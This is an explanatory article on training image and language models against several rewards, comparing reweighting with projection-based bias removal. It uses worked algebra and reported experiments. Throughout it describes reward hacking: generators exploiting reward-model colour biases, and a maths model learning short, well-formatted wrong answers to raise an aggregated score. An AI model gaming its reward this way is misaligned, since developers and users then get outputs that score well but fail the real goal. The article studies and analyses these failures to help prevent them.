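# Reweighting several rewards versus removing their off-target components

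## Why train on several rewards, and what does it mean for a reward to have a direction?

After training a language model or image generator on large collections of text or images, developers usually train it further so that people like its outputs better. They often use a second program, called a reward model, to give each output a numerical score, called a reward. They then adjust the original model step by step to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

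A single reward rarely measures everything a developer wants. An image should match its prompt and also look good, but it can do one without the other. Developers therefore often train on several rewards at once. The simplest way is a weighted sum, where they multiply each reward by a number, add the results and train on the total. Every reward model also has quirks, such as giving extra points to reddish pictures, and training tends to exploit them. Adding a second reward with different quirks may limit this exploitation.

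If the mixture still produces bad outputs, developers can change how much each reward counts, or they can change a reward's direction by cancelling or subtracting the part that does not serve the goal. We call the second repair directional correction. The idea that a reward has a direction comes from geometry.

### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models learn from comparisons. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to give each output a score such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

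probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every output's score would not change these probabilities.

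The human choices are noisy. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement between annotators of 65.7% and 59.7% on two widely used sets of image comparisons, where chance agreement would be about 50%. A reward model fitted to such data learns shared taste, but it can also learn anything else that happens to separate the winning images from the losing ones.

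### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for the next step. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. "Better" needs a baseline, and much recent work takes it from a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a language model that solves mathematics problems. GRPO compares each output with other outputs for the same prompt:

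advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four images made from one prompt score 0.23, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.37, their mean is 0.30 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. The update makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely, with the strongest push on the first and last. The standard deviation here divides by four. The other common convention divides by three, which gives advantages of ±1.21 and ±0.17, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate. GRPO also limits how much each update can gain from changing the probability of any one output. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64.

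If the four scores were instead 0.2993, 0.2999, 0.3001 and 0.3007, the advantages would be exactly the same. Differences too small for a viewer to notice would produce as strong a training signal as large ones, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025) identifies this amplification as a cause of failure in image training. For the same reason, multiplying a lone reward by ten does not change its advantages, so under GRPO a weight matters only when there is more than one reward.

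Image generators had to be adapted before GRPO would work on them. Many current ones turn random noise into a picture through a fixed sequence of steps, which leaves little variety to compare within a group. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes how a method called Flow-GRPO added randomness to those steps. Other methods don't use a group. They calculate how a small change to the image would change the score, and pass that information directly back into the generator. This is faster, but it works only if the reward model is differentiable, meaning that such a calculation is possible.

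Most versions of this training subtract a KL penalty from the objective to discourage the model from moving far from a reference copy, usually the model as it stood at the start. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's outputs. If the reference model gives two outputs a probability of 50% each and the new model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is just under 0.008.

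The penalty depends on how the probabilities have moved, not on whether the change was an improvement. It is the same whether the model shifts those two probabilities towards the better picture or the redder one.

### Reward hacking

A reward model approximates human judgement, and strong optimisation exploits its errors. This leads to reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward scores higher on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. In chatbots, the typical symptom is a long, confident answer that scores well but helps no more than a short one.

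Reward hacking can be visible in generated images. *Pref-GRPO* trained a generator on HPSv2, a popular image reward model, and the score kept rising while picture quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. With a different reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted into an unnatural dark style. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained another generator, Janus-Pro, on HPS and tracked several other measures. HPS and a separate aesthetic score rose, while measures of whether the picture contained what the prompt described fell.

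They also tested the reward models directly, on 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible faults, such as distorted objects, and the other did not. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Training on a reward like that does almost nothing to discourage malformed objects.

### Vectors, dot products and projections

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. If a reward model gives four points per unit of fine detail and three per unit of redness, its reward is the vector (4, 3), where the first number is for detail and the second for redness.

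The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. An image's score here is the dot product of its vector with the reward's vector, (4, 3). An image with detail 1 and no redness, (1, 0), scores 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4. A blurrier, redder image at (0.7, 0.5) scores higher, at 2.8 + 1.5 = 4.3.

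Suppose the user wants detail and does not care about redness. The target direction, along which outputs become more like what the user wants, is (1, 0). The rest of the reward, (0, 3), is its off-target component. An off-target component found in only one reward model is a reward-specific bias.

Halving the weight of this reward gives (2, 1.5). The detailed picture then scores 2 and the red one 2.15, so the red one still wins. Orthogonal projection instead removes the component along a chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged. For a vector v and a direction u of length one, it multiplies u by the dot product of v and u, then subtracts the result from v. With u = (0, 1), the dot product is 3, and subtracting (0, 3) from the original (4, 3) leaves (4, 0). The detailed picture now scores 4 and the red one 2.8.

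This worked neatly because the removed direction was at right angles to the target. The result also depends on identifying the bias correctly. If someone had misjudged it and removed (0.6, 0.8) instead, the dot product would be 4.8 and the remainder (1.12, −0.84). The reward would lose most of its pull towards detail and would now penalise redness, which nobody intended.

### Image reward models that score by dot product

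This geometry describes CLIP-type reward models almost literally. CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn an input into a long vector called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together. A CLIP-type reward model scores an image by the dot product of the image embedding and the prompt embedding. If both vectors have length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between them.

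For a fixed prompt, the text embedding is a fixed direction, and the score is how far the image embedding lies along it. Changing the words changes the direction. Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), uses this by scoring each image against a wanted and an unwanted description.

Four reward models appear often in this literature. CLIPScore is the simplest because it uses CLIP without further training. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives its formula as 2.5 times the cosine, with negative values set to zero. Setting them to zero is a precaution, since the original paper, *CLIPScore* (2021), reports no negative cosines between images and captions in the four collections it examined. PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score, here mostly versions 2 and 2.1) start from CLIP and train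 it further on human choices. ImageReward starts from a different network, BLIP, and, as Hong and colleagues point out, mixes image and text features before it produces a score. Its reward is therefore not a plain dot product, so a method that relies on moving the text arrow does not automatically apply to it.

The figures for training data below come from Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, and the biases from Shen and colleagues.

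| Reward model | Starting network | Human preference data | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | none | underexposed images |
| PickScore | CLIP | over 500,000 images with users' choices | purple images |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices on 433,000 pairs | reddish tones; over-saturation in v2.1 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 preference samples | overexposed regions |

### How well established are these biases?

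Shen and colleagues mention the colour and exposure biases in passing, as known failings of popular reward models. Other work on HPS broadly agrees. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias in HPS v2.1 towards glossy, over-smooth images.

Measurements are rarer. Yuan and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They trained two inpainting models on preferences taken from various reward models and had GPT-4 rate the results for brightness, complexity of composition and vividness of colour. With BrushNet, training on HPSv2 gave ratings of 81.3 for colour and 79.2 for brightness, compared with 70.6 and 73.5 for training on PickScore. With FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 also gave the higher ratings, but by about one point or less. How strongly a reward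 model's bias shows therefore depends heavily on the generator. Training on HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant images garish, but it improved the look of FLUX.1 Fill's plainer ones.

The same group looked for the cause in the training data by having GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each reward model's dataset. In the HPSv2 data, GPT-4 rated the winning images about 4.1 points more vivid and 3.6 points more complex than the losing ones. In the PickScore data, the differences were close to zero. This is a fair explanation of why HPSv2 rewards vivid pictures, but it explains PickScore less well. Yuan and colleagues describe PickScore as leaning towards dim, muted images, whereas data with almost no difference between winners and losers should produce a reward model with no lean. Because a single AI judge supplied all these ratings, I would trust the direction of the HPSv2 result more than the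 size of any gap.

Newer reward models still have this problem. HPSv3 uses a much larger vision-language network and 1.5 million annotated pairs, but *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a case where it scores a colour image above a black-and-white one even though the prompt asks for a black-and-white film look. Generators tuned on HPSv3 also began to ignore small but important details in prompts as a result.

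### Four spaces in which a direction can lie

The toy example had two conveniently named axes. Real methods work in several spaces, and "direction" means something different in each.

CLIP-type reward models score images in an embedding space, where each point represents an image or a prompt and no axis has a meaning on its own. A direction in this space might run from the embedding of "CG render" to that of "realistic photo". Whether moving along it makes pictures look more realistic to people depends on how well the reward model has learned those words.

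The space of measurable output features has axes that people can name, such as brightness, saturation, and the length of an answer. The GPT-4 ratings of inpainted pictures are points in a three-dimensional space of this kind. Biases are easiest to describe in such a space, but only if somebody has thought to measure them.

In the space of reward scores, each axis is one reward. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the image generator FLUX.1-dev averages 0.289 on HPS and 22.67 on PickScore, so it sits at the point (0.289, 22.67). A set of weights is a direction in this space, and the weighted sum is the dot product of weights and scores. Equal weights would give PickScore far more influence, since a 1% change in PickScore changes the sum by nearly as much as the whole HPS score. One remedy in the survey by Liu and colleagues is to compute GRPO advantages for each reward separately before taking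 the weighted sum. The Pareto front is the set of achievable points in this space where no score can rise without another falling.

The final space is that of model parameters, the numbers inside the generator that training changes, often billions of them. Every update is a vector in this space. The update that increases one reward can partly oppose the update that increases another, and a method can project one of them to remove the part that opposes the other.

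The neural networks that connect these spaces can distort angles, so two directions at right angles in one space may not be at right angles in another. Removing "redness" from an embedding may also change the picture's brightness, and a projected parameter update may still change a feature it was supposed to leave alone. So we can't tell what it means for a method to "correct the direction" unless we know which space the direction is in.

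### The claim

The contrast between weights and directions comes from Shen and colleagues, who discuss pairing reward models with opposite biases, such as CLIPScore, which is biased towards underexposure, and HPSv2.1, which is biased towards over-saturation. They grant that this can balance the biases, but argue that it "merely adjusts reward magnitudes rather than aligning optimization directions", and so produces a compromise between the two faults without removing either. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues extended this criticism to KL penalties, writing that both these and mixtures of rewards "primarily modulate the reward's magnitude".

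Both papers use this claim to motivate a new method, but it needs testing, and taken literally it is too strong. Adding two vectors generally produces a vector with a new direction. If one reward were (4, 3) and another (4, −3), where the second coordinate is redness, an equal-weight sum would cancel the redness exactly. Only experiments can show whether real reward models come in pairs like this.

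Directional correction also needs evidence that it works. After a method removes one bias, training may push the model toward another, so that pictures stop turning red and start turning waxy. This failure is called bias substitution. Someone also has to choose the target direction, and a given user may have preferred a different one. A higher reward score can't show that a method has avoided these problems, because reward hacking also raises the score. The evidence has to come from human judges or from measures that weren't used in training.

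## What can changing the weights do, and what can it not do?

Reweighting can change the direction of a sum of rewards, but only within limits that we can derive in a few lines of algebra.

### Splitting a reward into a target and its biases

Each reward is the sum of a part that serves the user's goal and parts that do not. For reward number k and an output x:

R_k(x) = a_k × target(x) + b_k × bias(x) + (other biases)

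Here target(x) measures how much the output has of what the user wants, and bias(x) measures an unwanted feature, such as saturation. The reward gives a_k points per unit of the target and b_k points per unit of the bias. Multiplying each reward by its weight w_k and adding gives:

weighted sum = (w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + …) × target + (w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + …) × bias + …

Each weight multiplies both the target component of a reward and its bias. A bias cancels out of the total when w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + … = 0, where w_i is the weight on reward i and b_i is the bias in that reward. Positive weights can do this only if the bias is positive in some rewards and negative in others, or absent from all of them. For two biased rewards, the bias cancels when w_1 / w_2 = −b_2 / b_1, so the reward with the stronger bias gets the smaller weight.

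If every reward is biased in the same direction, no positive weights will cancel the bias. The bias per unit of target, b / a, determines how much real quality an output can lose and still score higher. As long as every reward increases with the target, the mixture's ratio is a weighted average of its members' ratios, so it can't fall below the lowest of them.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the direction, so K rewards give K − 1 useful ratios to adjust. Cancelling one bias exactly normally takes one ratio. Two rewards can therefore cancel one bias, and ten can cancel nine, as long as the required weights are not negative.

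### An example with three features

Suppose two image rewards depend on three features: the target, saturation and smoothness. Reward A adds one point per unit of each. Reward B adds little for the target, subtracts points for saturation and adds one point per unit of smoothness.

| | Target | Saturation | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward B | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1/3 of A plus 2/3 of B | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
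| A with both biases removed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the saturation terms are 1/3 and −1/3, so they cancel. But the target term falls by about half while the smoothness term stays at 1, so the ratio of smoothness to target rises from 1 in reward A to about 2.1 in the mixture.

The weights affect what training would exploit. Suppose one change to a picture adds 1 unit of target quality, a second adds 1.2 units of saturation, and a third adds 0.8 units of smoothness. Under reward A, these changes earn 1, 1.2 and 0.8 points, so the garish, saturated picture scores highest. Under the mixture, they earn 0.47, 0 and 0.8 points, so the waxy, smooth picture scores highest, although under reward A alone it scores below the picture with better target quality.

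A third reward could fix this. Suppose reward C is (0.5, 0, −1), which penalizes smoothness. Weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 on A, B and C then give (0.48, 0, 0), which points exactly at the target. Algebraically, reweighting can remove every bias if there is a suitable opposing reward for each one. But reward models that learned from similar pictures and similar annotators may well all be biased in the same direction.

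The non-negative weighted sums of a set of rewards form a cone with the rewards along its edges. Changing the weights can point the sum in any direction inside this cone, but not outside it. Chen and colleagues' criticism that mixing leaves the direction of optimisation unaddressed therefore holds when the target lies outside the cone, but better weights would be enough when it lies inside.

Negative weights can produce rewards outside the cone, but they don't guarantee an improvement. A minus B is (0.8, 1.5, 0), which has no smoothness bias but a saturation bias 50% larger than A's. Subtracting one reward from another is already a simple kind of directional correction.

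### Removing a bias directly

The last row of the table needs only reward A. Subtracting one point per unit of saturation and one per unit of smoothness leaves (1, 0, 0), which keeps the target part unchanged. As before, this works only if someone has identified the bias directions correctly.

One way to estimate the biases is to measure them on a collection of outputs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe the method in general form. They choose features, such as an answer's length or how confident it sounds, and find the combination of these features that best fits the reward by least squares. To remove one feature, they subtract its fitted coefficient times the feature:

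corrected reward = R − coefficient × feature

Refitting on the same collection would give this feature a coefficient of exactly zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged. Subtracting a feature's term differs from orthogonal projection when features are correlated. If confident answers also tend to be long, subtracting the length term still leaves a reward for confidence, and therefore an indirect reward for length. Projection would remove that indirect reward too, along with some of the reward for confidence, which is a loss if confidence was part of the target.

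The coefficients also depend on which outputs were used in the fit. Suppose a reward rises steeply with saturation among dull pictures and levels off among vivid ones. A fit on dull pictures gives a large coefficient, and using it to correct the scores of vivid pictures would penalise them for extra saturation that had not raised their reward.

### Overall scale and relative weight

Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the direction of the total unchanged, but it can still change what a model learns under a KL penalty. Call the penalty's coefficient β. At the best solution, the quantity

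R(x) − β × log(new probability of x / reference probability of x)

must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, moving a little probability to that output would improve the training objective. Solving for the new probability gives the standard result, which Lamparth and colleagues also use:

new probability of x ∝ reference probability of x × exp(R(x) / β)

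The reward appears only divided by β, so multiplying the reward by a number c has the same effect as dividing β by c.

The mixture of A and B scores the better picture at 0.47 and the waxy one at 0.8. Suppose the reference model produces each half the time. With a KL coefficient of β = 1, the waxy picture's share rises to 58%. With β = 0.1, or with β = 1 and a reward ten times as large, it rises to 97%. No positive β makes the better picture more common than the waxy one. A strong penalty limits the damage by limiting all change, so I think the critics are right that the KL coefficient controls how far training goes and the relative weights control the direction.

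### What GRPO does to the weights

GRPO complicates this because it divides the summed reward by its standard deviation within each group of outputs. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out that all outputs in a group share the same divisor, so it changes the size of the update but not the rewards' relative weights. However, the variance of the sum includes each reward's variance and the covariance of every pair, and a reward with widely spread scores can dominate it. In their example with four outputs and three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91% of the total. The other two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 with each other but little influence on the size of the update.

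If one reward accounts for nearly all the spread, its weight cancels out, much as it does when there is only one reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this for language-model agents that earned an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Across a tenfold range of weights on that reward, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and training collapsed every time. Lowering the weight helps only once the other rewards contribute noticeably to the spread.

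Adding the rewards before normalising also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two outputs and two pass/fail rewards. If one output fails both tests, GRPO gives the pair advantages of ±0.71 whether the other output passes one test or both. The paper's alternative normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which raises the advantages to ±1.41 when the other output passes both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that ordinary GRPO gives outputs with equal totals equal advantages, whatever their separate scores.

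Separate normalisation can undo weights chosen to cancel a bias, because it effectively divides each reward's weight by the standard deviation of that reward's scores. If the three features in the table vary equally and independently, the standard deviation is 1.73 for reward A and 1.14 for reward B. The weights of 1/3 and 2/3 then act like 0.25 and 0.75, and the saturation term becomes −0.13, so the mixture gives less saturated pictures higher scores. The standard deviations also differ between prompts, so one pair of weights can't cancel the bias for every prompt.

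The equivalence between scale and β doesn't carry over to GRPO either, since normalisation removes the overall scale but not the effect of β. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) goes further and shows that the method settles on policies of a different form from the exponential one above. (A policy is a model's rule for choosing outputs, or in other words the probabilities it gives them.)

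The highest achievable reward also varies from prompt to prompt, and weights do not account for this. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this variation in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* by scoring 50 images for each of 20 prompts. They argue that training towards one common upper bound causes reward hacking for some prompts, and that no choice of weights can fundamentally prevent it. But the bound is a constant in the loss function they criticise, so it does not affect the direction of an update. Their argument is more convincing as a point about when to stop, because training continues on prompts where exploiting the score is the only way left to raise it.

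### Can weights reach every trade-off?

Maximising a weighted sum with fixed weights can also miss parts of the Pareto front. With two rewards, all pairs of reward scores with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last achievable point. If the front has a dent, the points inside it are never the last ones the line touches, whatever the weights.

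Suppose a model can produce three outputs, with scores on two rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The balanced output is on the Pareto front, since neither of the others beats it on both rewards. But if the weights add up to one, its weighted sum is always 0.4, and one of the other outputs always reaches at least 0.5, so no fixed weights will select it. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as one reason to adjust the weights during training.

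The objection is weaker for models that choose their outputs at random, as language models and image generators normally do. A model that produces (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both rewards and so fills in the dent. Researchers had assumed for over a decade that the set of achievable averages could have an irregular shape, but Lu, Herman and Yu proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that it is always convex, meaning free of dents, when policies can randomise. Every point on the front therefore maximises some weighted sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) adds that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, and that weights can still miss parts of the front if the policies must be deterministic.

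Flat faces make the weights hard to use. In an example from the same work, one action scores (0.2, 0.8) and another (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two has a weighted sum of 0.5, so training doesn't favor any particular mixture. With any other weights, training ends up choosing only one action. Lu, Herman and Yu found that, in general, almost all weights lead to a corner, and the few that don't will lead to one after a tiny change.

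Adding a curved term to the objective, such as a KL penalty, solves this. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with the penalty each set of weights has a single best policy, and that sweeping through the weights covers the whole front of the penalised objectives. The coverage is uneven. With the two actions above, a reference model that picks each half the time, and β = 0.05, equal weights keep the split at 50:50. A weight of 0.6 on the first reward gives the second action a 92% share, and a weight of 0.7 gives it 99%. Trying weights at intervals of 0.1 would therefore find almost nothing between an even split and a near-total preference.

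The convexity result applies to average scores, but a user often sees only one output. A generator that alternates between garish and waxy pictures may have excellent average scores on two rewards even though every picture has a fault. Someone who wants one balanced picture might prefer the (0.4, 0.4) output, which a weighted sum never selects. So I think the objection to fixed weights still holds for single outputs.

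Even if reweighting could reach the whole front, it would not remove a bias that all the rewards share. If they all favour smooth pictures, the outcomes on the front will tend to be smooth too. Varying the weights during training does not change this, because each update still follows a direction inside the cone.

### What happens to the target during training

So far the features have mostly been independent of each other. In real outputs they often rise and fall together, and this affects whether training on a mixture improves the target. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for a small training step under a KL penalty:

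change in an objective ≈ step size × covariance of that objective with the weighted sum

The covariance is positive when outputs with a higher weighted sum also tend to do better on the objective. It is calculated over the model's current outputs, so its sign can change during training.

Suppose that each feature in the three-feature example has a variance of 1, and that smoother pictures tend to have less of the target quality, with a covariance of −0.5. Training on reward A still improves the target, since 1 − 0.5 is positive. But training on the mixture, which cancels the saturation bias, makes the target slightly worse from the first step, since 0.47 − 0.5 is negative.

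Ba and colleagues report a result that fits this rule. They trained an image generator on CLIP scores alone. After 200 steps, two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had hardly changed. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

### The angle between the reward and the goal

This delayed decline is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation, the possible policies form a polytope, and a policy's average reward is the dot product of its point in the polytope with a reward vector. The vector for the proxy reward, which is used in training, points in a different direction from the vector for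 the true reward.

If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, following the proxy from inside the polytope at first improves the true reward too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. Training then continues along the face, in the direction of the proxy's projection onto it. If this direction makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the true reward, the true reward starts to fall.

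Suppose a generator can produce three pictures. The proxy scores the good one 4, the waxy one 5 and the malformed one 0, while their true values are 10, 4 and 0. If all three are equally likely at first, the average true value is 4.67. The steepest way to raise the average proxy score moves probability from the malformed picture to the other two. When the malformed picture's probability reaches zero, the good picture has probability 4/9 and the waxy one 5/9, and the average true value has risen to 6.67. After that, the only way to raise the average proxy score is to replace good pictures with waxy ones, which eventually lowers the average true value to 4, below its starting value.

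The same rise and fall appears with a KL penalty. In this example, the true average is 5.96 at β = 2 and 4.72 at β = 0.5. Multiplying the proxy by four at β = 2 would also lower the true average to 4.72, although it leaves the angle unchanged.

Karwowski and colleagues use the angle to decide when to stop training. If the angle is at most θ, their rule is to stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled drops below sin(θ) times the length of the projected proxy. In the three-picture example, the angle is about 47 degrees, so the threshold is 74% of the initial rate of gain. When training reaches the face, the rate drops to 19% of its initial value, so the rule stops training there, which is the best point.

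They tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it caused a large loss of reward, averaging 10% to 44% depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. The experiments support the mechanism, but they don't show how often learned reward models for text or images behave this way.

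For a single prompt, the cosine of this angle is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward when every possible output counts equally. If the three features in the table vary equally and independently, we can calculate the angles from the table. Reward A is 55 degrees from the target and the mixture is 65 degrees from it, even though the mixture has one bias fewer. Any positive weight on B makes the angle wider than it is for A alone. Removing only the smoothness bias from A would narrow its angle to 45 degrees. Removing both biases would bring the angle to zero, as would adding reward C with the right weights.

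## What happens when real models are trained on mixed rewards?

Researchers first mixed rewards by averaging several reward models trained to score the same thing. When one model scores an output too highly, the others may not, so averaging reduces individual errors but not the errors that all the models share. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues for the finding that these ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

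Newer work mostly combines rewards for different things, such as an answer's correctness and length. These rewards are less likely to share a bias, but some may be much easier to earn than others.

### A rising total and falling accuracy

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Three equally weighted rewards gave an answer up to one point each for being correct, following a required format and keeping its length under control. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length score therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2, as the model learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were mostly wrong.

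With equal weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 2 points, while a correct but long and badly formatted one earns only 1. An answer that meets all three requirements earns 3, but training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Once all the answers in a group are wrong, they have the same accuracy score, so accuracy has no effect on their GRPO advantages and little in the training moves the model back towards correct answers.

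Unlike HPSv2, which has a hidden bias toward red, the format and length rewards measured what they were supposed to measure. The problem came from adding them together.

The damage lasted to the end of training. Average accuracy across three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it, and accuracy on AIME, the hardest set, fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. Equal weights did not always cause a collapse, since the same recipe raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5% to 15.9%. The training algorithm also mattered. Qwen3-4B-Instruct finished at 54.3% under the same equal weights when trained with PPO, an older method that learns to predict rewards instead of comparing outputs within a group.

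### Giving more weight to rewards that lag

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). Despite its name, it changes weights and does not perform an orthogonal projection. After each training step, it gives every reward a priority:

priority = shortfall × volatility × stagnation

- shortfall = softplus(5 × (average over all rewards − this reward's average))
- volatility = 1 + standard deviation / this reward's average
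- stagnation = softplus(−5 × recent change in this reward's average)

Softplus(z) is log(1 + exp(z)), which is near zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. AMRP then rescales the priorities so that the weights average one. It smooths the averages over time to keep the weights from changing abruptly.

Suppose the three rewards are pass/fail, with steady averages of 0.1 for accuracy and 0.95 each for format and length. The weight on accuracy becomes about 2.87, and the other two fall to about 0.07 each. A wrong answer that passes on format and length now earns 0.13 points, while a correct answer that fails on both earns 2.87.

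AMRP raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average test accuracy to 60.7%. The model's format and length scores were about 70, compared with 94 under equal weights, so the unweighted average of the three scores was 66.8 with AMRP and 75.4 with equal weights. Most people who use a mathematics model would accept that trade. However, AMRP favoured accuracy only because accuracy was lagging, and it would have favoured format if the format had been harder to learn than the mathematics.

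The group also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others. Accuracy reached 45.9%, better than with equal weights but worse than before training. This is a weak test of fixed weights, because a correct but untidy answer earns the same 1.5 points as a tidy wrong one.

AMRP also helped with questions that required cited sources. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness score was 65.7 with AMRP and 37.4 with equal weights, and its citation score was 85.4 with AMRP and 81.0 with equal weights. In open-ended chat, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to rise together, the gain was only about half a point. The reward model used in training also graded the chat test, so the result can't show whether the chatbots were exploiting the reward model.

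### Following the gradients or the Pareto front

Lu and colleagues, who criticised fixed weights for missing non-convex parts of the Pareto front, propose two other ways to adapt rewards during training. They tested both mainly on the language model Qwen3-8B, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

Their hypervolume-guided method keeps the user's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a changing number. The hypervolume is the volume of the region in reward-score space that lies below the best checkpoints found so far. (A checkpoint is a saved version of the model.) After each step, Lu and colleagues measure how much the new checkpoint enlarges this region and set the multiplier to:

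0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(increase in hypervolume)

The multiplier is 0.5 if there is no increase and approaches 2 if the increase is large. It scales all the rewards equally, so it doesn't change the direction of their sum, and GRPO's normalisation should cancel it. Consistent with this, the method changed accuracy under GRPO by +1.8, −0.7 and +0.3 percentage points with three different sets of weights.

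The gradient-based method does change the relative weights. A reward's gradient is the direction in parameter space that increases that reward fastest. The method raises the weight of rewards whose gradients have a large dot product with the sum of all the gradients. If three rewards had gradients of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), the sum would be (3, 0) and the dot products would be 6, 3 and 0. A reward therefore gains weight if its gradient is still large and points in a similar direction to the others. AMRP, by contrast, would give more weight to whichever reward was lagging, even if its gradient opposed the others.

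During training, the weight on conciseness fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Under GRPO, the best checkpoints averaged 83.6% accuracy, the same as the most accurate fixed-weight run, but their answers averaged 650 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 831. All three fixed-weight runs, including the one with equal weights, reached about 83% accuracy, so none of them collapsed here.

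For two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy, and dynamic weighting helped little. Better weights help a model find a good compromise between accuracy and length, but they can't remove the tradeoff when the model needs longer answers to solve a problem.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues explain these collapses with a small mathematical model. There is a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, and both are pass/fail. The policy chooses among three behaviours:

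- The idle behaviour earns nothing.
- The easy behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the primary one with probability η.
- The hard behaviour earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

If training adds the two rewards, each with a weight of one, the easy behaviour's average reward is higher by (1 − η)(1 − ρ).

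With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard behaviour succeeds at the primary task 91% of the time and the easy one only 10% of the time. Yet the easy behaviour scores higher on average, with 1.10 points against 1.01 for the hard one.

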